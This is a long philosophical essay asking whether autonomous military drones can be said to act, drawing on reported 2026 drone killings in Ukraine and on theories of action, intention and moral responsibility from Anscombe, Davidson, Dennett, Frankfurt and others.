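# Can an Autonomous Drone Act? Agency, Subject and Object, and Responsibility for Lethal Machines

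## What an autonomous drone does between launch and strike

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that, once launched, selects and strikes a target without further human input. Armed forces have flown uncrewed aircraft for decades, but usually a pilot on the ground watched a video feed, chose what to hit and steered towards it. Armies can now do without the pilot by using cheap computers that recognise objects in camera images. Russia and Ukraine are both testing such drones, and in 2026 journalists reported two cases in which they seem to have killed people, one in the city of Zaporizhzhia and one near the town of Bakhmut.

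Philosophers, lawyers and theorists of technology disagree about how to describe these killings. Some say the drone itself attacked, while others say it is only a complicated munition and all the actions were those of the people who built, programmed and launched it. The answer seems to matter for responsibility, because people ordinarily look for whoever did something before they decide whom to blame. Engineers and reporters write that a drone "searches", "recognises" and "decides", and it is hard to describe the machine without such verbs. Because the dispute is about whether these verbs are true of a drone in the same sense as they are true of a soldier, this section first describes how the drone works.

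### From launch to detonation

Much of what determines a strike happens before launch. Developers gather images, label the objects in them and train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, until its output matches the labels. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* puts the usual number of images in the thousands and gives "military truck" and "person" as typical categories. A network trained to recognize only "truck" and "fuel tank" has no label for an ambulance, so it will either miss the ambulance or label it a truck.

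The user, meaning the person who launches the drone or orders its launch, then sets an area and a category of target, which can be as broad as the developers allow. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026) describes how a small team in Russia built software that could pick targets in the category "person" and issue the command to detonate without anyone confirming the strike.

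After launch, the autonomous version of the Molniya, a mass-produced Russian attack drone, flies to its area along preprogrammed waypoints, and its onboard network then takes over search, identification and attack, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable, so another Russian drone, the V2U, navigates by comparing its live camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times Australia.

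Over the area, the camera keeps recording. Each frame reaches the computer as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of every point in red, green and blue. In a typical design, detection software turns that grid into a list of candidates, and each candidate consists of a rectangle around some shape in the picture, a category, and a score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every candidate whose score falls below a threshold that someone set in advance. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and one frame yields three candidates: "propane tank" at 0.83, "propane tank" at 0.64 and "truck" at 0.41. The truck drops out. A further rule settles which of the two tanks to attack, for instance by taking the higher score, and the drone now has a target. (What a score of 0.83 means, and how often such scores mislead, is less obvious than it looks.)

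To steer the drone, the software measures how far the chosen rectangle lies from the point in the picture that the drone is flying towards. If the rectangle lies to the left of that point, the drone turns left. The software repeats this with a new camera frame many times a second, until the drone hits something or the software gives the command to detonate.

People wrote or trained every step in this sequence. They picked the categories, the threshold, the rule for choosing between two tanks, and the area. But nobody had to know at launch that a tank stood behind the shop, or that the drone would turn towards that tank rather than the one beside it. That selection depends on how the software processes one particular frame while nobody is watching.

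### Loops, and two meanings of "autonomy"

Military writers classify weapons by the role a person plays in operating them. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives the common scheme. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon does nothing until somebody completes the action, as with a pistol. With a person *on* the loop, the machine does part of the work by itself while somebody supervises and can step in. With people *out* of the loop, the weapon, once activated, both selects and engages its targets. The entry illustrates selection and engagement with Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Its radar detects and identifies an object, which is selection. The system then uses the object's direction and speed to determine whether to treat it as a target, which is part of engagement.

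According to the entry, a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot is still an on-the-loop weapon, because a person has selected the target. The same is true of most of the "AI drones" in the war in Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian outlet's summary of New York Times reporting, reports that the two armies had until then used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

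A commander can switch a sentry gun on and off, but *Warfare* treats the person as out of the loop rather than on it, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself while switched on. *Warfare* concedes that the difference is one of degree. The classification seems right, because a switch that nobody could reach in time gives little control. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under steady pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He may well be right about the pressure, but an operator who always defers could still refuse, while an autonomous drone has no operator in a position to refuse.

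Knowing how little people intervene between launch and strike does not tell us what, if anything, takes their place. The word "autonomous" can confuse the question because it has two meanings. In engineering, a system is autonomous to the extent that it runs without intervention, so even a washing machine halfway through its programme is slightly autonomous. In ethics, the word keeps its Greek meaning of giving oneself the law, and an autonomous person governs her own conduct by aims and principles that she can examine and, if need be, give up. Neither kind of autonomy implies the other. A soldier whose sergeant watches her every move has hardly any autonomy in the engineering sense, yet she can think an order over and disobey it. A drone that flies for an hour with no radio link has plenty of autonomy in the engineering sense, but the missing link does not show that it has any in the ethical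 sense.

*Warfare* separates the two by reserving another class, "a loop of its own", for a machine that could debate the merits of what it did. According to the entry, no such machine exists. Ordinary usage varies more. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has long argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, notes in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that some people call any "fire and forget" munition autonomous, while others reserve the word for something more like the agency of recent AI agents. In "autonomous drone", the word has only the engineering sense. Anyone who concludes from the name that the drone governs itself, and should therefore answer for itself, has confused the two meanings.

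### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On the evening of 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), citing the regional administration, reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

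On 24 August the New York Times reported that nobody had been steering the drone that killed them, citing Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it. Meduza lists their evidence. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas through which an operator could have reached them. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images in its memory and code showing which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

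This evidence comes from one side in a war, and the New York Times shows the wreckage of two other drones, not of the one that killed the three civilians. Outsiders can therefore check mostly the type of drone, for which the evidence is fairly strong. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographed modules were Jetson Orins. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had already described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board, in a post covered by Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

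According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach to its target, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Three people died at a place that neither the users nor the software had selected, which matters for the philosophical and legal analysis of the case.

Reports differ on how much the operators had chosen. The Insider reports that they sent the drone to a specific gas station, where the software selected a target. Digital Trends agrees and adds that the target was "most likely" propane tanks. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators programmed the drone to destroy the propane tanks, and so selected a category of target but no particular victim. Sparrow points out in Jacobin that people chose gas cylinders as the target, chose the service station and decided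 to fire, and he is not sure that a drone with so little left to decide was fully autonomous.

These accounts all draw on the same New York Times investigation, so the number of accounts supporting a version is not evidence for it. They also conflict less than they appear to. Setting or training a drone to attack propane tanks is choosing a kind of object, whereas flying at the tank by the east wall is choosing one object of that kind. No account describes a person choosing the particular object, and all are consistent with people having chosen the station and trained the software on certain kinds of object, apparently including propane tanks. The reports support this much if the Ukrainian investigators are right about the hardware and the code.

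It is unclear whether the software would have accepted only propane tanks as targets that evening. Meduza and Tom's Hardware both refer to target types in the plural. If several were active, the onboard software also determined the preference for a tank over, say, a parked truck. The damage does not settle the question, because the drone hit a wall. The city's defenders now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition.

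### The test near Bakhmut

The evidence for the second case is much thinner. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that Ukrainian forces had sent out ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" about two years earlier. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* relays the details. The drones were meant to search one stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. Operators saw no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Afterwards piloted drones flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

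So far, only Kokhanovskyy has vouched for this. Ars Technica and many other outlets have covered the test, but UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that it killed anyone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. There is no recording of the attack. The deaths were inferred from what the piloted drones later showed, on a stretch of front where soldiers were dying from many causes. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and gains if people believe they work. But he described something his own defence ministry's rules prohibit, which would be an odd thing to invent. The test is best treated as a credible but unconfirmed report. His description of what such a drone does is useful even if the body count turns out to be wrong.

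If the software in the Bakhmut drones was to strike whatever it detected, it had less sorting to do than the Zaporizhzhia software, which had to tell a propane tank from everything else at a gas station. Which soldiers died at Bakhmut depended mainly on who happened to be there. The comparison is useful because Bakhmut otherwise looks like the more extreme delegation, since people were the targets and no operator could call off the attack.

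### Three machines for comparison

Much older weapons share that last feature. A landmine lies where somebody buried it and explodes under whoever steps on it. A heat-seeking missile steers itself toward the hot exhaust of an aircraft that a pilot chose before firing, even as the aircraft turns. A drone flown by a pilot also has software that keeps it level in the wind, but a person watches the video, picks the target and steers the drone until it strikes.

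| Machine | What people settle | What happens without them | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | The place, and the pressure that sets it off | The explosion, under whoever arrives | Only by clearing the mine |
| Heat-seeking missile | The aircraft to attack | Steering towards the heat | Usually not after launch |
| Drone flown by a pilot | The target, during the flight | Keeping the aircraft level | Yes, almost until impact |
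| Zaporizhzhia drone | The gas station and the kinds of object | Selecting one object and steering to it | No |
| Bakhmut drones, as reported | The stretch of front and the mode | Search, selection, steering and detonation | No |

The boundaries between the table's rows are less sharp than they look. Sparrow observes in Jacobin that some modern anti-tank mines can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and that some count the vehicles that pass so that a whole column is inside the minefield before the first explosion. He adds the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles by itself until somebody switches on an air defence radar, then dives at the radar. He takes such weapons as evidence that the Zaporizhzhia drone could do little that was new. One could equally conclude that the puzzle is older than the drone. People designed and placed every one of these machines, and each time something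 then happens without them. In which of these cases, if any, does the machine do something that a person does not?

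## Acting intentionally and for reasons

Whether any of these machines acts depends on what counts as acting. In the loosest sense, acid acts on metal and the moon acts on the tides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that in this sense there are agents virtually everywhere, and a landmine is one of them. Philosophers who ask whether a drone can act usually have a narrower sense in mind, in which a soldier acts when she fires at a truck but not when she trips and falls against it. The standard account of that difference comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who developed it in the 1950s and 1960s.

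### What makes a movement an action

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe calls an action intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense of a request for the agent's reason. A soldier who pulls a trigger can answer that she did it to stop the truck. If her knee jerks under a doctor's hammer, the answer will instead be about nerves and tendons. Anscombe noticed that people sometimes reject the question by saying that they did not know they were doing the thing. A man sawing a plank may not know that it belongs to Smith. He can say why he is sawing a plank, but not why he is sawing Smith's plank, although both describe the same action. His action is intentional when described as sawing a plank, but not when described as sawing Smith's plank.

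Davidson used the same idea to define an action as an event that is intentional under at least one description. Suppose a woman turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. She didn't intend to alert him, but alerting him is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Tripping over a kerb is not intentional under any description, so it is something that happens to a person rather than an action.

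Davidson also thought that her reason for flipping the switch consisted of a desire and a belief. She wanted the room to be light, and she believed that the switch would make it so. The desire and the belief make sense of what she did from her own point of view, and they also cause it. Anscombe did not think of reasons as causes, but Davidson had a good argument for doing so. A soldier may want to protect her unit and also hate the driver of the truck. Either motive would make sense of the shot. If she fired to protect her unit and not out of hatred, something must make that true, and the obvious explanation is that the desire to protect her unit caused her to fire and the hatred did not.

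Someone can act for a reason without consciously thinking of the belief and desire behind the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson gave the example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. The cook acts intentionally as long as he would have reasoned from his desire for a better taste and his belief that spice would improve it, had he been aware of them. A soldier trained to fire within half a second can therefore also act for a reason when she does so. So an autonomous drone's speed and its lack of anything like deliberation do not by themselves show that it fails to act.

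### Deviant causal chains

A person's belief and desire can cause the movement they give him reason to make, without his acting. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. Brewer, a philosopher at King's College London, holds that an explanation by reasons ordinarily requires that the person does the thing because of a belief or desire, and that the belief or desire makes it intelligible as rational. The climber's case meets both requirements. But the loosening of his grip was not an action, so Brewer adds that genuinely acting for a reason must meet a further condition.

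In another case, a nephew plans to kill his uncle for the inheritance. On the way to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew acts, since he is driving, but he does not kill his uncle intentionally. Philosophers call both cases deviant causal chains. Defenders of the causal theory reply that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", which they have been trying to define for fifty years. Davidson doubted that anyone would succeed and suggested treating the theory as a set of necessary conditions for action.

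Cases like the nephew's are easy to construct with autonomous drones. Three people died at Zaporizhzhia when the drone hit a wall. Nobody has shown that its users wanted to kill civilians, but suppose they did, and that they meant to do it by blowing up a propane tank. They then got what they wanted in a way they had not planned. Whether they killed these people intentionally seems to depend on what the plan was. If it was to kill certain people by exploding a certain tank, the deaths look like a fluke. But if it was to send explosives into a neighbourhood and kill whoever happened to be near, hitting the wall was one of the ways that plan could succeed.

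The more a user leaves open at launch, the harder it is for the result to count as deviant. A user who sends out a drone to strike whatever it detects, as at Bakhmut, can hardly say afterwards that it killed the soldiers in a way she had not planned, because she planned few of the details.

If the Zaporizhzhia users wanted only to destroy fuel, they killed three people unintentionally, much as the woman who flipped the light switch unintentionally alerted the burglar. They have less excuse than she does, though, because she had no reason to think anyone was in the house, while people who attack a gas station in a city can expect someone to be nearby. Foreseeing a death is not the same as intending it, but someone who foresees a death cannot plead ignorance, as the man who did not know the plank was Smith's can.

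### How far the user's deed stretches

Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for our ability to describe an action narrowly, as a bare movement, or more broadly, to include what followed. Suppose an operator presses a key, and by doing so launches a drone, attacks a gas station and kills a man. If Anscombe and Davidson are right, she has performed only one action, and each description includes more of its consequences. Alvin Goldman held instead that there are as many actions as kinds of thing she has done, each generating the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers now think little else depends on the count. That seems right here, since the killing is the operator's on either view. On the one-action view, she had finished her part in the killing before the drone had found anyone to kill. This sounds odd, but it only means that her pressing of the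 key later turned out to have been a killing.

Davidson took the accordion effect to be a mark of agency because it applies to people and not to things. If a batter hits a ball through a window, the batter broke the window. The ball also broke it, in a causal sense, but nobody says that the bat did, although the swing of the bat caused the breakage. We attribute the consequences to the batter, however many objects lie in between. When a newspaper reports that a drone killed three people, "killed" may mean no more than "broke" does when we say that the ball broke the window.

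We usually stop counting the consequences of a person's action as part of that action once another person chooses to act. If the operator persuades a colleague to launch the drone, and the colleague could have refused, the colleague killed the man and the operator only had him killed. The same may be true when the operator deploys an autonomous drone. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case, he writes, one deputes an agent whom one does not then directly control, and there are already legal and moral ways of dealing with that. If the drone is an agent in the way the soldier is, its user has the man killed but does not kill him.

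Robert Sparrow has drawn much the same conclusion and finds it appalling. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, quotes him as holding that the robot's agency would come between the person who launched it and the death, so that one could not plausibly say that person had killed anyone. Nobody would then have decided whether the target should live or die, which Sparrow considers profoundly disrespectful to the enemy. Skerker and colleagues object that a robot could break the link between launcher and victim only if it were a full moral agent, in which case the robot would have made the decision.

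In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of the argument depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing. If the people who order it into action do the killing and the robot is only their means, then whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. A 2016 reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect*, goes further and calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory.

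An attack dog has a much better claim to beliefs and desires than a drone has, yet if a handler sets his dog on a man and the dog kills him, few people would say that the handler killed nobody. This suggests that Sparrow's robot would have to be an agent in a very demanding sense. So the users' actions at Zaporizhzhia and, if the report is true, at Bakhmut included at least the killings. At Bakhmut the users also killed intentionally under the description "killing whoever is there", but not under any description that picks out one soldier rather than another, because they had no particular soldier in mind.

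None of this settles whether the drone also acted. A commander and a soldier can both have a part in the same death, and perhaps a user and a drone can too.

### The argument that drones do not act

The standard account suggests a short argument that they cannot:

1. Whatever acts does something intentionally.
2. Whatever does something intentionally has beliefs and desires.
3. An autonomous drone has neither beliefs nor desires.

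It follows that an autonomous drone does not act.

People do many things unintentionally, such as alerting burglars, so the claim linking action to intention can only be that every action is intentional under some description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele argues that this holds even for decisions. Someone who decides to attack the left-hand tank did not first intend to decide on that tank, or she would already have decided. But she did intend to settle which tank to attack, and on Mele's view her decision is intentional under that description. His view also helps in assessing the claim that a drone "decides" between two tanks. When the software compares 0.83 with 0.64, the comparison settles which tank the drone will attack, but the programmer who wrote the rule is the one who intended to have it settled that way.

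Some philosophers think an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without any prior intention. Their view does not support the claim that a drone acts, because they mean a power to begin something that earlier events did not bring about, and nobody thinks that a camera frame, a threshold and a steering rule amount to such a power. Other accounts of agency require only the pursuit of a goal, not intention. If one of them is correct, the argument shows only that drones do not act in the way people typically do.

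The second premise is less secure than it was in 1963. Davidson at first identified an intention with a suitable belief and desire. Many philosophers now side with Michael Bratman, who regards intentions as a distinct kind of state, separate from beliefs and desires. An intention settles what one will do and guides further planning. Someone who intends to fly to Kyiv on Monday stops considering Tuesday and starts looking for a hotel. Perhaps a machine could have states that function this way without having anything like human desires.

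An autonomous drone has something that looks a little like an intention. Once the software has selected a tank, it may keep tracking that tank from frame to frame instead of choosing again each time. But the selection leads the drone only to steer, not to look for means, notice that one aim conflicts with another, or drop the plan if it no longer has a point. So even if an intention can exist without a desire, a drone of this kind does not seem to have an intention.

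Anscombe's question gives the same result more directly. The soldier can say why she fired without watching herself to find out, whereas a developer must examine the drone's code and recorded images to say why it turned left. If a text generator connected to the drone printed "because there was a propane tank on the left", the sentence might well be true, but it would still be a report about the drone unless what it stated had also guided the turn.

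### The intentional stance

Most people will accept without argument that drones have no beliefs or desires. Daniel Dennett did more than any other philosopher to make this claim seem to need an argument. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and asking what it would be rational for it to do given them. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance. He thought that if it reliably predicts what a thing does, then that thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

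People in Zaporizhzhia already take this stance. Those who prop plastic sheeting around the propane tanks can reason that the drone wants to hit tanks and believes that whatever looks like a tank is one, so they should make the tanks look like something else. They don't need to know anything about thresholds or training images. If Dennett is right, the success of such reasoning would be enough for the drone to have beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that, on his view, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems.

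But the same reasoning works for a heat-seeking missile. A pilot who releases flares can say that the missile wants the hottest thing in the sky and will mistake a flare for an engine. Dennett accepted simple cases like this, and even allowed that a thermostat has beliefs of a sort. He could still exclude the landmine, because saying "it wants to explode under whoever steps on it" adds nothing to what we can predict from the pressure plate. Even so, beliefs and desires do not separate the autonomous drone from older weapons like the heat-seeking missile.

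People also adopt this stance easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometrical shapes, and the viewers described what the shapes wanted and intended. So when engineers and reporters talk about drones in the same way, their words are weak evidence that drones want or intend anything.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff proposed a stricter test for animals, under which we may credit an animal with states that represent the world if doing so is the best explanation of its behaviour and not just a useful way to predict it. By the same test, a machine would count as an agent when reasons explain its conduct better than anything else does. This test is fairer, and some machines could in principle pass it, but it is not easy to pass even for animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which are simpler mechanisms,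 can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do.

For the drones in Ukraine, the steering rule is a simpler and more complete explanation than a desire to hit tanks. It accounts for every turn, including turns towards things that are not tanks, so adding that the drone wanted to hit the tank explains nothing more.

Most defenders of the standard theory would raise a more basic objection to Dennett's view, that a description can be useful without being true. Forecasters may find it convenient to say that a storm is trying to reach the coast. On this realist view, someone has a belief only if she has an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and can combine with other such states in reasoning. Suppose a soldier believes that there is a fuel tank behind the shop. If she then sees a child beside it and remembers an order to spare children, she can conclude that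 she should hold her fire. The same belief about the tank now helps to support a different conclusion. The label "propane tank" in the drone's software has only one effect, and the drone has nothing to combine it with.

Davidson went further and thought that only creatures with a language can have beliefs, which rules out drones but also dogs and babies. The weaker requirement, that beliefs must be able to work together in reasoning, is a better basis for the argument. It is enough to exclude the drones described so far, and it does not exclude every machine by definition. Whether the drone's internal states represent anything and whether action also requires experience are separate questions.

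### Reasons why, and reasons for which

Reporters often give reasons for what a drone did, and can rightly say, for example, that it turned left because a tank stood on the left. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) explains why this does not show that the drone acted for a reason. There are always reasons *why* a machine behaves as it does. Its programming supplies what he calls the structuring cause, and its surroundings supply the triggering cause. But a reason *for which* someone acts is a consideration that they take to favour the action.

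Sandis gives the example of oversleeping. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping is a reason why he missed it, but he did not miss it for that reason. If he goes to see his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, the oversleeping is the consideration on which he acts. The same fact can be either kind of reason, and the word "because" does not show which is meant.

A mistake makes the difference clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her infidelity can neither justify nor explain the killing. But Othello took it to count in favour of killing her, and we have to mention it to understand what he was doing. Now suppose that a drone dives at a water cylinder which its software has labelled "propane tank". The label explains the dive completely,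 and we need not add that anything on board took propane to count in favour of diving. The people who trained the software did think that propane counted in favour of an attack, and that was their reason.

Inheriting a goal from people does not give a drone a reason for what it does. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022, describes the autonomous weapons of the near future as inheriting their goals from us. Soldiers also get goals from other people and still act, but a soldier who receives an order has to take it as a reason for doing something, and she may have her own reason for obeying, such as loyalty or fear of punishment. When a developer adds "fuel tank" to a drone's list of targets, the drone does not accept the change and could not have refused it.

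### Whether a machine could make a moral judgement

Some philosophers have argued against autonomous weapons from this incapacity. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wanted objections that better engineering could never remove and that, if possible, would not apply to driverless cars.

Their first argument is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could codify moral judgement as an exhaustive list of principles. They argue that nobody can, so machines cannot exercise moral judgement and should not decide whom to kill.

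The argument relies heavily on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle and thoughtful a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. For example, a rule against attacking ambulances seems wrong to apply when an ambulance is carrying mortar shells to the front. An exception for that case would not settle what to do when an ambulance carries both shells and wounded men, and further exceptions would run into similar problems. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that good moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Even people who believe in principles often concede that applying them takes judgement, since a rule that requires proportionate force, for example, does not specify how much force is proportionate.

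So the claim about morality is at least plausible, but the claim about machines is much less so. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the legal scholar John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that the latter claim overlooks machine learning, in which a program infers its own principles from a large set of examples. Danaher adds that a sufficiently detailed emulation of a human brain would not need a list of principles either.

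The drone in Zaporizhzhia modestly illustrates the point about learning. Nobody could write down what a propane tank looks like from every angle and in every light, so the drone's developers trained a network on pictures instead. If recognising propane tanks does not require codified rules, it is hard to see why recognising cruelty must. Disagreement may be another obstacle. People who label pictures can usually check whether something is a propane tank, but in the hardest moral cases the labellers would disagree and have nothing further to check. This is a serious problem, but it does not show that such learning is impossible. The drone's own software learned nothing about morality, so it makes no moral judgements whichever side is right about moral learning.

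Purves and colleagues must also address the possibility that a machine without moral judgement might still do less harm. They accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and of execution, which they distinguish from moral mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions gives an invented example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a morally wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the situation, while a machine does so 5 per cent of the time. Many people would say we should not prefer the soldier. To disagree, one must hold that a combatant's reasons for killing matter, as well as whom he kills.

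### Killing for the right reasons

The second argument Purves and colleagues give is that to kill permissibly in war, one must kill for the right reasons. In the just war tradition, a state must have a just cause for going to war and must also fight *for* that cause, not use it as a pretext. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to individual soldiers in battle, and they can cite Augustine, Aquinas and Thomas Nagel in support. On Davidson's view, acting for a reason takes a belief and a desire. On the main alternative, a version of which Schlosser defends in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, it involves taking something to be a reason. Purves and colleagues think that a machine can neither have beliefs and desires nor take something to be a reason, so an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it always strikes the right people.

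One reply is that soldiers do not always kill for the right reasons either. Imagine a man who hates a certain ethnic group and has long wanted to kill its members. A state in which that group is the majority invades his country, so he enlists. He shoots only enemy combatants and never uses excessive force. He has broken no rule about whom soldiers may attack or how, so an army could punish him only for his thoughts. If his killings are permissible, it is hard to see why a machine's would not be.

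Purves and colleagues answer that something about what he does is morally wrong, and that most of us think so when we consider whether we want him in the army. They then describe a second soldier who is closer to a machine, in a passage that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. This soldier is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in suffering, but he does not treat harm to a person as a reason against doing something. He likes following orders, fights within the rules, and is effective because nothing troubles him. Purves and colleagues say that anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should be equally uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon. They admit that some sociopaths will always get past the recruiters, but they distinguish tolerating this from adopting a policy of filling the ranks with sociopaths, which is how they see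 the large-scale use of autonomous weapons. They think there is a strong reason against using such weapons, but that saving enough lives could outweigh it.

Two of the three, Purves and Jenkins, have since conceded a good deal. Writing with Michael Skerker, they observe that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. They add that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would even favour replacing them with machines. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that this conclusion does not require such a low view of soldiers. Ordinary troops are likely to act for the right reasons but may not, and he thinks it morally better to deploy a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason than to take that chance. Only ideal troops would be preferable on grounds of motive, and even then one could object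 that sending machines saves soldiers' lives.

How one weighs this probably depends on whether having no motive is better than having a bad one. It may be better for the victim's family to learn that nobody hated him. But given the earlier argument about action, the comparison with the sociopath is also flawed, because the sociopath acts and a drone may not. He has beliefs and desires, and he follows orders because he enjoys it. He troubles us because he is capable of having reasons but lacks the ones that matter most. A drone that has no reasons at all is not a worse sort of soldier. If it does not act, then it no more kills for the wrong reasons, or for none, than a shell does, and the demand for right reasons must apply to somebody else.

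The intention behind a drone's attack would most naturally be that of the person who launched the drone. Dombrovszki argues similarly that, given the chain of command, it is enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. He accepts that motives matter in ordinary life, where giving Mary flowers is generous if meant to cheer her up and spiteful if meant to make her boyfriend jealous. But he denies that each soldier must meet the same standard for an attack to be just. To those who compare autonomous weapons to sociopaths, he replies that armies want machines that carry out instructions without any moral sense of their own.

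Purves and colleagues could reply that a commander's reasons are too general. The users at Bakhmut may have had a good reason to attack enemy soldiers on that stretch of front, but they had no reason to kill these two men in particular, since they did not know the men were there. The same is true, however, of an artillery officer who shells a trench and of anyone who lays a mine. Purves and colleagues accept that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, although they add that its ability to spare civilians might well outweigh this. But the objection depends on what "choose" means. If the improved mine chooses as a soldier does, it is not clear why it could not have reasons. If it only sorts targets, as the drone's software sorts tanks from trucks, then the only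 people who made a choice are those who laid it.

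## Pursuing a goal without intentions

The argument that drones do not act rests on the premise that whatever acts does something intentionally. Harry Frankfurt attacked that premise in 1978 with the example of a spider. When a spider walks along the ground, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls the strings to produce the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not move them. Frankfurt thought the same difference exists between a soldier who steps off a kerb and one who trips over it.

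*Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs the argument in five steps:

1. Spiders' lives contain a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. People's lives contain the same contrast.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intention cannot explain it in people either.

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, stalks other spiders and will take a long detour to reach one. This looks a good deal like planning, and might suggest that some spiders have intentions. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, also a set of lecture slides, quotes Buehler, who holds that many animals control their behavior flexibly without having conceptual intentions, and that spiders very likely have none. Even if *Portia* did have intentions, that would do little to weaken Frankfurt's argument, because he could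 use a spider with simpler behavior as his example.

The claim that the two contrasts are the same is easier to dispute. A soldier's shot may be her own in the way that a spider's steps are its own, and also in a further way that involves her reasons. If so, Frankfurt has found something that spiders and people share, but human action involves more. Even this modest conclusion matters for drones, because it means that one kind of acting requires no intention.

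### Guidance

Frankfurt thought that a movement is an action when the agent guides it while it is happening. A driver coasting downhill is still driving even if she touches neither the pedals nor the wheel, because she would correct the car if it began to drift. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) uses this idea to argue for abandoning causal theories of action altogether. The climber whose hands went slack did not control his grip, and on Di Nucci's view we can say so without first working out what it means for a belief and a desire to cause a movement "in the right way".

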